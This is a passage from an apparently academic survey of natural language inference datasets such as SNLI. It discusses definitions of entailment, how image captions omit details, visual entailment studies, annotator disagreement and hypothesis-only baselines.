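On the strict reading, the caption about the dogs entails "There are animals outdoors" because the hypothesis is true in every situation that fits the caption. The hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick is neutral because it is true in some of those situations and false in others. Blanck and colleagues leave open which situations □ should cover. Because NLI allows the use of world knowledge, they suggest counting only situations similar enough to the real world.

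Under the strict reading, a pair with an impossible premise still gets two labels. No situation makes "Oswego is and is not the capital of New York" true, so there is no situation in which it is true and a hypothesis is false, and none in which both are true. The premise therefore both entails and contradicts any hypothesis, such as "El Paso is the capital of Texas". The possible-premise reading avoids this by adding ◇*p*, the requirement that at least one situation makes the premise true. An impossible premise is then neutral towards every hypothesis, and every pair gets exactly one label.

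Blanck and colleagues argue that this reading suits SNLI because a caption that accurately describes a photo must describe something possible. They cite Feng and Hunter, who found no self-contradictory premise in a random sample of 1,000 pairs from a version of SNLI with explanations. A model trained on such data gets no examples with impossible premises, so it is unlikely to learn the classical rule that a contradiction entails everything.

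However, if the premise is possible, ◇*p* is true and □¬*p* is false, so the formulas for the possible-premise reading reduce to those for the strict reading. The two readings therefore give the same labels to all the original SNLI pairs with possible premises. Blanck and colleagues had to use hypotheses as premises to look for a difference between the readings.

### Swapping the sentences

On the strict reading, contradiction works in both directions, because if no situation makes *p* and *h* true together, their order does not matter. On the possible-premise reading, the swapped pair is a contradiction only if *h*, now the premise, is possible. On this reading, the swapped pair is not an entailment, whether or not *h* is possible.

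Blanck and colleagues tested both predictions on a version of the neural network RoBERTa that had recently been among the best on SNLI. They trained it on SNLI after replacing 75,000 pairs with ones that a large language model, DeepSeek-R1, had written from similar instructions. They then swapped the sentences in SNLI test pairs and recorded the network's new labels. The table covers the pairs the network had labelled correctly in their original order.

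| Original label | Swapped pairs | Now entailment | Now contradiction | Now neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 3,023 | 0.4% | 79.5% | 20.1% |
| Entailment | 3,094 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.1% |
| Neutral | 2,800 | 12.8% | 8.7% | 78.5% |

Of the 3,023 contradictions, 79.5% kept their label, as the strict reading requires, and 99.6% did not become entailments, as the possible-premise reading requires. Blanck and colleagues took this, along with similar results from longer chains of sentences, as a sign that the possible-premise reading fits the network's behaviour better, but added that the data do not yet fully separate the two readings.

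The percentages are weaker evidence for the possible-premise reading than they appear. The strict reading predicts that a swapped contradiction remains a contradiction, while the possible-premise reading only rules out entailment, so a network that called every swapped contradiction neutral would fully satisfy the second prediction. Entailment is also easy to rule out here, because a short hypothesis rarely supports all the details of a caption. The two readings differ only if the hypothesis is impossible. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false of the running dogs but possible, so both readings predict that the swapped pair is still a contradiction. Unless about a fifth of the hypotheses describe impossible scenes, the 20.1% that became neutral need another explanation.

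Blanck and colleagues found a partial explanation when they examined 100 of the swapped contradictions by hand. Of the 50 that had become neutral, half had "the" in the new premise and "a" in the new hypothesis, or a similar reversal. Only 8 of the 50 that had stayed contradictions did. In the original order of the pair about the man and the uniform, "The man is sleeping" refers back to the man who inspects the uniform. After the swap, "The man is sleeping" comes first, so "A man inspects the uniform" seems to introduce a second man, and both sentences can be true. The swap changes what the sentences refer to, but the formulas require each sentence to keep its meaning. In another 7 of the 50 pairs that became neutral, both orders could reasonably count as neutral, so the original label was doubtful.

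The neutral pairs are harder to explain. Whether *p* and *h* can be true together doesn't depend on their order, so under both definitions, swapping a neutral pair with a possible premise cannot make it a contradiction. The network nevertheless called 8.7% of the neutral pairs contradictions after the swap, so neither definition describes its behaviour exactly.

Blanck and colleagues also noticed that a hypothesis tends to keep its old label when it appears again with a different premise. For one test, they took a caption, a hypothesis neutral to it, and a third sentence that DeepSeek-R1 had written for that hypothesis. If the third sentence contradicted the hypothesis, it could logically either contradict the caption or be neutral to it. For instance, "The dogs are ignoring the stick" contradicts the claim that they are running to catch it, but could be true or false given the caption. The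 network predicted contradiction between the caption and the third sentence in 87.1% of such cases. If the third sentence followed from the hypothesis, the network predicted entailment in 59.0% of cases and contradiction in 3.0%. Some of the predicted contradictions may be correct, since a sentence that conflicts with the hypothesis often conflicts with the caption too. But a network that relied only on the wording of the third sentence would show the same tendency.

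### How strict the labels should be

Gubelmann and colleagues (2024), whom Blanck and colleagues quote, concluded that SNLI and MultiNLI are best "conceived as aiming at deductive validity". They cited the wording of the task, which asked for "definitely" true captions and "necessarily" true hypotheses. Blanck and colleagues objected that this leaves open which notion of validity is meant. If validity covers every conceivable situation, the label for the embracing children is wrong, since people in a strange enough world might be able to run while embracing. If it covers only situations that respect ordinary facts, most of the labels can count as valid, but their validity then depends partly on those facts. The instructions support Gubelmann and colleagues' conclusion as an account of what the designers asked for, but they are weaker evidence of what the workers did.

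Korman and colleagues, a group of philosophers and information scientists, rejected logical validity as a definition of entailment. They argued that it is too generous because a difficult theorem follows from its axioms even if no reader could see how. They also found it too strict, because "There are Algerians in France" ought to follow from "There are Algerians in Paris", but validity rules this out since Paris could in principle come to belong to another country. They started instead from the RTE organisers' idea of what a typical reader would infer, and revised it to handle counterexamples.

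In one example, "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" supports the conclusion that he does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing that few readers have heard of. Hardly anyone would think of drawing that conclusion, so Korman and colleagues asked what a reader *would be justified* in inferring. In another example, John enters a raffle with a million tickets. He has most probably lost, but the text leaves open who won, so they also dropped the organisers' reference to what is "most probably true". In their final version, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis states from what the text states.

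The raffle example is a good objection to any definition based on probability alone. John's single ticket has a 999,999 in a million chance of losing, so his loss must be more certain than the inference that the cardinal shot in May 1993 died that year. Yet the organisers accepted the cardinal's death as an entailment, while few people would accept John's loss as one. The new definition still leaves annotators to decide when a reader is justified, which is no easier to specify than "very probable".

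It also makes entailment depend on the reader. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" supports "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, most of whom know the city, but not for most other people. Korman and colleagues accepted this and defined entailment relative to a group of users. They also accepted that entailment can fail over a long chain. Each step of a long proof may follow obviously from the one before, even though no ordinary reader could get from the axioms to the theorem. On the strict reading this cannot happen, because if *p* entails *h* and *h* entails a third sentence, *p* entails the third sentence too. The predictions of Blanck and colleagues' network followed that rule in 96.8% of 2,975 cases, but each case involved only two short steps between captions, which is too few to test the disagreement between the two definitions.

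Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, proposed counting what a text implies as entailed, but under a separate label. They start from a sentence in which Kim, after reading some reviews, "had to go stuff himself with cheesecake". Readers gather, without being told, that Kim found the reviews unpleasant. An *explicit entailment* follows directly from the words and grammar, for example by paraphrase. An *implied entailment* needs a further step, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge or an understanding of conversation. Neutral and contradiction keep their usual definitions.

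To build a dataset for the scheme, Havaldar and colleagues used the language model Gemini-Pro to turn existing examples of indirect answers and social norms into 10,000 premises, each with four hypotheses. In one premise, Teresa asks "Do you want to hang out later?" and Alicia replies "I could do with a stiff drink". The implied entailment is that Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa later. They also trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of entailment and ran it on older datasets. It classified 9.33% of the entailments in SNLI and 3.68% of those in MultiNLI as implied. Human checkers agreed with 92% of the classifier's decisions.

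Havaldar and colleagues trained a model on SNLI that recognised 94.3% of the explicit entailments in the new dataset but only 50.0% of the implied ones. A model trained on MultiNLI recognised 96.5% and 52.8%. They treat this as a failure to understand implied meaning. That may explain some of the errors, but others follow from the older definition. Alicia might want to drink alone, so a worker looking for a caption that is "definitely" true would have good reason to call the pair neutral. The new dataset counts that answer as a mistake, so the low score does not by itself show that the model missed the implied meaning.

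Giving implied entailments their own label, instead of loosening the standard for entailment, lets a user who wants only what the text states set them aside. But the new label covers both conclusions that follow with certainty after some logical reasoning and guesses like the one about Alicia's plans. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch had wanted to keep these two kinds apart. Havaldar and colleagues divide entailments by how much the reader has to work out, not by how certain the result is.

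Implied meaning can also count against an entailment. Korman and colleagues cite an example from the guidelines for the fifth RTE challenge. The premise that 30 people were killed in a train accident near London was not to count as entailing that 27 people died in a train accident, presumably because readers take "27" to mean exactly 27. In strict logic the entailment holds, because 30 deaths include 27. A dataset that follows ordinary reading will therefore reject some logically valid inferences, as well as accepting some invalid ones.

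Logical analysis can show that a definition leaves no room for neutral pairs, and it can work out what else an annotator must accept after accepting a given definition. It cannot determine which situations □ should cover. *Reverse-engineering NLI* provides an example. Two of its authors labelled 100 pairs by hand to check their data, and they had to discuss 14 of them before they could agree. In one, the premise was "they are singing in a christmas program" and the hypothesis was "People are performing on stage". One chose entailment and the other neutral, and they settled on neutral. Both knew the formulas, but they disagreed about whether a Christmas programme without a stage was likely enough to consider, which depends on what people know about Christmas programmes and how cautious they want to be.

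## Captions, photographs and details left unmentioned

The caption about people singing in a Christmas programme does not mention a stage, and the annotator who chose entailment assumed there was one from general knowledge. Readers of SNLI often have to decide whether to assume such details, because a caption describes only part of a scene. Crowdworkers who needed a sentence that "might be true" could add a detail the caption left out.

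Bowman counted about 39 neutral pairs among the 100 he examined by hand. In eight of them, the worker had kept most of the premise and inserted a prepositional phrase (four pairs) or an adjective or adverb (four pairs). He illustrated the method by turning "There is a duck" into "There is a duck in a pond" and "There is a large duck". Only one pair with another label contained such an insertion.

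Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, used a broader category for any hypothesis that adds facts, opinions or feelings missing from the premise. One example pairs the premise "Woman reading a book in a laundry room" with the hypothesis "The book is old". They put 167 of 527 SNLI test pairs, or 32%, in this category. The sample contained 171 neutral pairs, but they did not report how many of those were in the category. Such additions may also leave typical words in neutral hypotheses, which a program can learn to recognise.

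### What an omission tells the reader

On the strict reading, nearly any detail the hypothesis adds to the caption makes the pair neutral. A hypothesis that the woman's book is old, for example, is neutral because the caption fits both an old book and a new one.

Ordinary readers also draw conclusions from omissions. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) gives an example with the word "some". Someone who hears that Jo ate some of the cake infers that Jo did not eat all of it, because a speaker who knew that Jo had finished the cake could have said "all". Linguists call such a suggestion an *implicature*. It goes beyond the literal meaning, so the speaker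 can add "in fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradicting themselves.

A caption can also suggest things it doesn't state. Suppose it reads "A man plays guitar on a stage". Most people who saw a guitarist in a bear costume would mention the costume, so its absence from the caption is a good reason to think he isn't wearing one. Hardly anyone would mention his watch, so its absence is almost no evidence of whether he is wearing one.

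Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let π be the share of such scenes that contain the detail, and let *q* be the share of captioners who leave the detail out when it is there. If nobody mentions a detail that is absent, then

P(detail present | caption omits it) = π*q* / (π*q* + 1 − π).

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the argument:

| Hypothesis | π | *q* | Probability given the omission |
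|---|---|---|---|
| The man is wearing a bear costume. | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| The man is wearing a watch. | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| The man has a foreign coin in his pocket. | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

For the costume, the top of the fraction is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 and the bottom is 0.00005 + 0.999, which gives about 1 in 20,000. For the watch, the fraction is 0.388 / 0.988, or about 0.39. The watch is therefore nearly 8,000 times as likely as the costume. Most of that difference comes from the general knowledge that watches are 400 times as common, and the omission adds a further factor of about 20. The coin shows the effect of rarity alone. It is as rare as the costume, but nobody could see it in a photo, so leaving it out of the caption does not lower its probability.

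All three hypotheses are neutral on the strict reading, since each could be true or false of a man who fits the caption. A reader who thinks in probabilities might still call the costume a contradiction and the watch neutral. Annotators could record that difference by giving a probability instead of one of three labels.

The closed-world assumption is a cruder way to read an omission, since it treats everything a description leaves out as absent. It works well for a railway timetable, which is meant to be complete, so a traveller who sees no train listed at 9:15 can safely conclude that there is none. Captions are not meant to be complete. Applied to the guitarist, the assumption would make all three hypotheses contradictions, although in the invented figures 39% of such men wear a watch. The argument from Grice's maxim rules out a detail only to the extent that a captioner would have mentioned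 it.

That argument depends on what the captioner was trying to do. A person who earns a few cents for one sentence may leave out something striking to save effort, and a reader who suspects this will infer less from the omission. The calculation also doesn't show that annotators reason this way. A direct test would compare the labels people give for details that are equally rare but differ in how noticeable they are, like the costume and the coin. Research on captions and photos offers less direct evidence, such as how often captioners leave things out.

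### What captioners mention

*A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) includes a rough estimate from 500 Flickr photos in which annotators labelled the objects thoroughly. The average photo contained about eight main objects, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them. Anyone who applied the closed-world assumption to these captions would therefore treat about two thirds of the main objects as absent.

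*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) made a similar comparison for 73 kinds of object in MS COCO, another large collection of captioned photos, and reported that even the object with the largest gap appeared in captions about half as often as in the photos. Figures like these are real counterparts of *q*, but they describe common objects, so they don't show how often captioners would leave out a bear costume.

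Captioners seem to leave things out by choice. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), researchers asked people to include particular kinds of information that captions usually lack, and the new captions contained more of it, so the information was not too hard to put into words. This fits Grice's account, in which speakers give what they think the listener wants. It also makes omissions harder to interpret, because the reader of a premise has not seen the captioner's instructions.

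Captioners sometimes mention that something is missing. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, searched Flickr30k, the source of nearly all SNLI's premises, for negative words such as "no", "not" and "without". They found 892 different captions, about 0.56% of the collection, though 31 of these were false hits. In MS COCO the share was 0.54%. The most common use, with 488 cases, was to point out a notable absence, as in "A man without a shirt playing tennis" and "A woman at graduation without a cap on". Missing shirts accounted for 282 of the captions and missing shoes for 59. In another 90, the captioner denied an action that a viewer might expect, such as by noting that nobody is helping a woman who has fallen.

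Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite an existing explanation that people use negation when a scene departs from what they expect. The assumption that captioners never mention absent details is therefore only approximately true. Nobody writes that a tennis player is wearing a shirt, because readers will assume it, so a caption that mentions neither a shirt nor its absence is some evidence that the player is wearing one.

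It is unclear how strong that evidence is. In 86% of the photos with any negative caption, only one of the five captioners had used a negative word, and van Miltenburg and colleagues concluded that negation is a subjective choice. If the other four had not mentioned the missing shirt at all, a single caption without a negation would be weak evidence. But the search did not cover words such as "shirtless", so some of the four may have described the bare chest in other terms. The study also started from captions that contain negations, so it cannot show how many notable absences no captioner mentioned.

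Captions can also contain too much. The captioners had instructions to describe only what they could see, but van Miltenburg found in earlier work that they often made *unwarranted inferences*, guesses that go beyond the photo. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports the same habit among Dutch and German captioners, who often described a woman with an infant as the mother. For one photo, people writing in English, Dutch and German all suggested that the woman was the grandmother. According to *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023), the guesses usually concern what people are doing and why, their ethnicity, their occupation and how they are related. Some captions mention people who are not in the picture. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) gives the example of "a child's room" for a photo with nobody in it.

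These guesses don't make the label of a text-only pair wrong, because the annotator takes the premise as given. If a caption reads "A mother holds her baby", the hypothesis "A woman holds her child" follows, even if the woman in the photo is not the baby's mother. The guesses matter when researchers go back to the photo, because it may not support everything in the premise.

### Hypotheses from other people's captions

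Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, built a dataset in which nobody wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. Each of its 10,000 items has four captions of one Flickr30k photo as its premise. The hypothesis is an automatically shortened caption, either the fifth caption of the same photo or a caption of an unrelated photo. To make word matching less useful, they kept only hypotheses in which at most half of the content words also appeared in the four captions. Five crowdworkers then labelled each item.

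The instructions did not require certainty for either entailment or contradiction. Workers were to answer "yes" if the sentence could definitely or "very probably" describe the scene, and "no" if it probably could not. Lai and colleagues also told them they could usually accept extra information as true if the captions made it likely. A worker who followed these rules would label many unmentioned details by how likely they were instead of calling them neutral.

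One item resembles the bear costume example. All four captions describe a couple enjoying ice cream outdoors. Three mention a park, and two mention other people nearby. The hypothesis, "A shirtless man sitting", is labelled a contradiction, although none of the captions rules it out. Lai and colleagues explained that a missing shirt would be salient in this scene, so the hypothesis is probably false if no caption mentions one.

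Four captions make this argument stronger than one. If captioners decide independently what to mention, *q*⁴ replaces *q* in the formula. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of such scenes include a shirtless man sitting down and that half of all captioners would leave him out. One caption that omits him lowers the probability to 2.6%, and four lower it to 0.3%. For the guitarist's watch, three more captions lower the probability only from 0.39 to 0.37. The real effect of extra captions is probably smaller, because the captioners all looked at the same photo. If the man sat far in the background, all four might have ignored him.

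The ice-cream item illustrates the researchers' explanation but does not test it. The crowdworkers gave no reasons for their labels, and some may have chosen "no" because the sentence seemed to describe a different scene, a reason the instructions also allowed.

Across the whole dataset, crowdworkers rarely agreed that a pair was neutral. On average, 82% chose the final label for entailments and 78% for contradictions, but only 42% for neutral items. On a typical neutral item, about two of the five workers chose neutral, and the other three were split between entailment and contradiction. SNLI's neutral pairs look much clearer, perhaps because workers wrote each hypothesis to be neutral. A sentence written for another purpose may be quite likely or quite unlikely given the captions, and people can disagree about whether that is enough to count as entailment or contradiction under a "very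 probably" rule.

Part of the low figure comes from how Lai and colleagues set the final labels. They decided 26% of the items themselves, either because no label had a majority or because the five workers split three to two between entailment and contradiction. Of all the final labels, 18% differed from a majority vote. When they resolved a three-to-two split by choosing neutral, none of the workers had picked the final label, which lowers the average. Each item also has four captions, and the instructions were looser than SNLI's, so the source of the hypotheses is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

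For the 1,000 development items, Lai and colleagues also had crowdworkers label the hypothesis against each of the four captions separately. In 21.8% of these items, none of the separate labels matched the label for the four captions together. In one such item, the captions describe football players facing each other, and the hypothesis is "The team waiting". The hypothesis was neutral to each caption alone but followed from all four together, because one mentions a player waiting for the ball and the others make clear that he has teammates. Each captioner left out something that another included, so a label based on a single caption depends partly on which caption the dataset used.

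### Putting the photo in place of the caption

Because the premises are captions, researchers can go back to the photos and check how the scenes looked. In *visual entailment*, the photo replaces the written premise, while the hypothesis and the three labels stay the same. Ning Xie and colleagues introduced the task in 2019 with the SNLI-VE dataset, which replaced each SNLI caption with its photo and kept the original label.

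Vu and colleagues had already linked SNLI pairs to their photos, and had checked the gold labels in their sample of 527 pairs both for the text alone and with the photo added:

| Gold label | Wrong for the text alone | Right for the text, wrong with the photo |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | 7% | 1% |
| contradiction | 16% | 1% |
| neutral | 2% | 31% |

In one of their examples, the premise is "People trying to get warm" and the hypothesis is "People are outside on a chilly day". The people could be indoors, so the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, but the photo shows whether the hypothesis is true. In *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), Do, Camburu and colleagues checked another 150 neutral pairs and found that 30.6% of the labels did not fit the photo. In *e-ViL* (2021), Maxime Kayser and colleagues checked the neutral pairs in a sample of 535 and found that 38.6% of the labels did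 not fit.

These papers call the mismatches labelling errors, which is correct for SNLI-VE, where the label is supposed to describe the photo, but that doesn't make the same labels wrong in SNLI. A neutral label covers all the scenes that could fit the caption. The photo shows only one of them, so it often settles a question the caption leaves open. In Vu and colleagues' sample, the neutral labels were the least often wrong for the text and the most often wrong for the photo.

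The strict reading also predicts that the other two labels will still hold for the photograph. If the caption is accurate, a hypothesis that is true in every scene fitting the caption must be true in the photographed scene, and a contradicted hypothesis must be false there. The rate of 1% suggests that unwarranted inferences seldom affect the labels, even though captioners make them regularly. The 16% of contradictions that Vu and colleagues rejected based on the text alone have a different cause, possibly that the annotators did not always assume that both sentences describe the same scene.

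In one SNLI pair discussed by Kayser and colleagues, the premise is "A man and woman getting married" and the hypothesis is "A man and woman inside a church". The label is neutral, which is correct because the caption gives no location. But another person who captioned the same photo described an "open air wedding", so the hypothesis is false of the photo. To filter such pairs out of the training data, Kayser and colleagues ran a text-only NLI model on each hypothesis with each of the photo's five captions, and removed a neutral pair if the combined scores pointed strongly to another label. In their hand-checked sample, the filter reduced the share of unsuitable neutral labels from 39% to 24%. Many of the remaining cases presumably involve details that none of the five captioners mentioned.

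Do and colleagues also had crowdworkers relabel all the neutral pairs in the development and test sets, with three people looking at each photo. About 62% stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions and 17% became entailments. These figures partly test the closed-world assumption, which treats omitted details as absent. In at least 17% of the pairs, it seems, that assumption would have been wrong, because the hypothesis was true of the scene although the caption had left it open. Among the pairs that did not stay neutral, the hypothesis was true about 45% of the time. Workers who needed a sentence that might be true evidently tended to choose ordinary details like the watch rather than striking ones like the bear costume. SNLI is therefore poorly suited to studying the effect of striking omissions, since its neutral pairs contain few of them.

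Photos leave some questions open too. Do and colleagues had three of their team independently label 100 random pairs of a photo and a hypothesis, and all three agreed on only 54. The disputes often concerned emotions ("sad woman"), matters of taste ("the sign is ugly") and vague terms ("crowded"). Crowdworkers also disagreed, and the team discarded more than 5% of the relabelled pairs because each of the three workers had chosen a different label.

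The model that Do and colleagues tested scored 73.0% on the original test labels and 73.2% on the corrected ones, though the second figure is an average of its accuracies for the three labels. When a label was changed, any answer that had matched it became wrong, so some answers must have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right to keep the scores so similar.

### One picture for many possible scenes

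In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) went in the opposite direction, from text to picture. They gave each premise to an image generator and asked a model that can read images to label the hypotheses against the generated picture. The idea comes from the definition of entailment, since a picture shows one situation in which the premise is true. On 100 SNLI premises with one picture each, their version with GPT-4o correctly labelled 86% of the entailments and 98% of the contradictions, but only 39% of the neutral pairs.

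One premise describes three men standing on grass "by the water", and in the hypothesis they are by a lake. The text can leave the kind of water unspecified, but an artist or program illustrating the scene has to draw a lake, a river or the sea. If the picture shows a lake, the hypothesis looks like an entailment.

Ignatev and colleagues hoped to solve this by generating five pictures of each premise. If some showed a lake and others did not, the mixture would indicate that the pair was neutral. But the generator tended to include a detail in all five pictures or leave it out of all five. With GPT-4o, a majority vote over the five pictures got only 37% of the neutral pairs right, and averaging the answers got 48%. The strict definition of neutral requires a reader to consider scenes that are possible but not typical, whereas the generator repeatedly drew the typical scene. It would presumably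 never put the guitarist in a bear costume, so a labeller who relied on its pictures would count the costume as a contradiction.

### The same people with caption and photo

If disagreement about neutral pairs came mainly from missing information, people should agree more once they see the photo. *In the Eye of the Beholder* tested this. Monica Riedler, Jasmin Orth, Raffaella Bernardi and Barbara Plank chose 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption, and the same five judged it against the photo later, after other items. They gave a reason and a certainty rating with each label. Earlier comparisons had used different people for the two versions, so a label could have changed because the annotator was different.

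Most of the 21 annotators were master's students in computer science. The others were PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and three of the study's four researchers. Few were native speakers of English, though they rated their own reading ability highly. When they saw the captions, they kept most of the pairs neutral but changed 31 to entailment. When they saw the photos, the majority label changed in 51.1% of the pairs.

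That percentage does not estimate how often photos change neutral labels in SNLI. Riedler and colleagues used the corrected labels from *e-ViL* to pick equal numbers of neutral pairs that become entailments, become contradictions or stay neutral when the photo is considered. Two thirds of the pairs would therefore have changed if the annotators had agreed with every corrected label. A better estimate is the figure of about 38% from Do and colleagues, who relabelled all the neutral pairs in two sections of the corpus.

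The photos did not clearly reduce disagreement. This table shows how the five labels were divided, with the annotators' mean certainty on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Division of the five labels | Pairs, caption | Pairs, photo | Certainty, caption | Certainty, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 105 | 92 | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| 4–1 | 68 | 68 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| 3–2 | 39 | 46 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 11 | 4.82 | 4.69 |
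| 2–2–1 | 4 | 8 | 4.75 | 4.62 |

To summarise such divisions, Riedler and colleagues used *entropy*. If *p*(*y*) is the share of annotators who chose label *y*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*).

Entropy is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 for a 4–1 split and about 1.52 for 2–2–1, the most divided outcome possible. Mean entropy was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photos. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.15, so the data are compatible with no change or a modest rise. When Riedler and colleagues excluded the judgements of the three annotators who also ran the study, the two means were almost identical.

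Although the average was stable, individual pairs changed a lot. Disagreement fell in 63 pairs and rose in 85. In another 27, all five annotators switched to the same new label, as one would expect when a photo supplies a missing fact. In one pair where disagreement rose, the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog" left open whether "A hunter is posing with his dog", and all five chose neutral. With the photo, two stayed with neutral, two chose contradiction and one chose entailment, because they used different parts of the evidence in it. Those who chose contradiction thought the man was shooting and therefore not posing, while the one who chose entailment focused on the signs that he was hunting.

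In other pairs, nothing in the photo could settle the question. When the premise described a dog playing with a football, three annotators said nobody can tell whether the dog is happy, and two said a playing dog probably is. The same people gave the same answers when they saw the photo. They disagreed about how much evidence a claim about feelings requires, and adding detail to the premise could not resolve that disagreement.

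In the written reasons, one annotator seems to use closed-world reasoning about a hypothesis that placed a scene in Colorado. Given the caption, the annotator chose neutral because the people could be there. Given the photo, the same annotator chose contradiction and wrote that there was "no evidence it is Colorado". Few photos show which state they were taken in, so the strict label is still neutral. A different annotator rejected a hypothesis because a girl's parents did not appear in the photo. The closed-world assumption is more reasonable here because people who are present at a scene are often visible, though the parents could have been outside the frame. The study did not measure how common this kind of reasoning is.

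Riedler and colleagues also compared each annotator's two explanations for the 170 pairs in which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of the 850 comparisons, the annotator gave the same label for a different reason, so two matching labels can reflect different readings of the scene.

### Models with captions and with photos

Riedler and colleagues gave the same 225 pairs to 13 models that accept both text and images. The models matched the annotators' majority labels on 70% to 91% of pairs with captions and 45% to 62% with photos. The models were openly available and fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so the scores do not show how the largest current systems would do.

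The raw gap exaggerates the difficulty of photos. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored up to about 86% with captions, where nearly all the majority labels were neutral, but only 37% with photos. For a fairer comparison, Riedler and colleagues looked at the 81 pairs for which the majority chose neutral with the photo. On these pairs, every model still scored 12 to 42 percentage points lower with photos than with captions.

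The models had particular trouble rejecting hypotheses. With photos, they recognised 81% to 100% of the entailments but only 4% to 42% of the contradictions. A model would produce this pattern if it accepted a hypothesis whenever anything in the picture resembled it.

Earlier results raise doubts about how much such models use the photos. When Vu and colleagues added photos to one of the best text models of 2018, its accuracy on SNLI rose only from 86.4% to 87.0%. When they replaced each photo in a difficult subset of the test pairs with the least similar one in the test set, the model's accuracy on that subset fell by less than one percentage point.

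Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, tested Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters, on the relabelled test set. Without special training, it scored 44.5% with the photos and 36.0% with a black image in place of each photo. Always choosing contradiction, the most common label, would have scored 38.8%. Given a black image and the hypothesis "2 basketball players", the model answered "entailment" and explained that the image showed two people in basketball jerseys.

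After training on photo pairs with the corrected labels, the same model reached 83.3%, with neutral still its weakest label. Pitta and colleagues did not report testing the trained model on black images, so the higher score could come from better use of the photos, clues in the wording of the hypotheses, or both.

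## Models shown only the hypothesis

A *hypothesis-only baseline* is a classifier that learns from hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, and then labels new hypotheses without their premises. Researchers can use it to measure how well the wording of hypotheses predicts their labels.

Labelling a hypothesis without its premise looks impossible, because the correct label depends on the premise. In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, Tsuchiya gives the example "Two children are swimming in the pool", which follows from "Two boys are swimming in the pool" but contradicts "Two women are swimming in the pool".

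When a model is given only the hypothesis, its best guess is the label for which workers would have been most likely to write that sentence across all premises, rather than for one particular premise as with complete pairs. If workers wrote the same sentences equally often for all three labels, no classifier could beat chance. Each premise comes with a hypothesis for every label, so the choice of premises does not favour any label. A score well above chance must therefore come from differences between the sentences that workers write for each label.

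### Two thirds of SNLI without the premise

Students noticed the problem first. In their 2016 Stanford course project report, *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman described a weakness in SNLI alongside their main work on adding image features to NLI models. Potts credits Keselman with observing that hypothesis-only models are strong. Three research groups independently published the same finding in 2018.

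In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and two-word sequences. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres in the training data and 52.3% on other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

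Tsuchiya used an even simpler method called Naive Bayes. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the words of the hypothesis, the program chooses the label *y* that maximises

P(*y*) × P(*x*₁ | *y*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *y*).

It counts how often each word occurs with each label and multiplies the resulting probabilities, as if the words were independent of one another. On SNLI this was enough for 63.3%. The *confusion matrix*, which sets the program's answers against the gold labels, shows that it found clues to all three:

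| Program's answer | Gold label entailment | Gold label neutral | Gold label contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 2,275 | 644 | 706 |
| neutral | 508 | 1,976 | 563 |
| contradiction | 585 | 599 | 1,968 |

On SNLI, Tsuchiya's hypothesis-only model correctly identified 68% of the entailments and 61% of both the neutral pairs and the contradictions. On SICK, the same method answered "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs and scored 56.7%, the same as a program that always answers "neutral". Both datasets describe everyday scenes in similar vocabulary, so Tsuchiya suspected that the difference came from how people made the sentences. SNLI's workers wrote their own hypotheses, while SICK's creators derived theirs from existing sentences by rule.

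Poliak and colleagues explored this possibility with ten datasets, using a neural network that read only the hypothesis. This table gives eight of them, with development scores for MultiNLI and test scores for the rest:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
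| SICK | rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Lai and colleagues' four-caption dataset | captions by other people | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SciTail | answers to science questions, reworded as statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| DPR | a noun in place of a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FN+ | a possible paraphrase in place of a word | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SPR | templates filled in by program | 86.6% | 65.4% |

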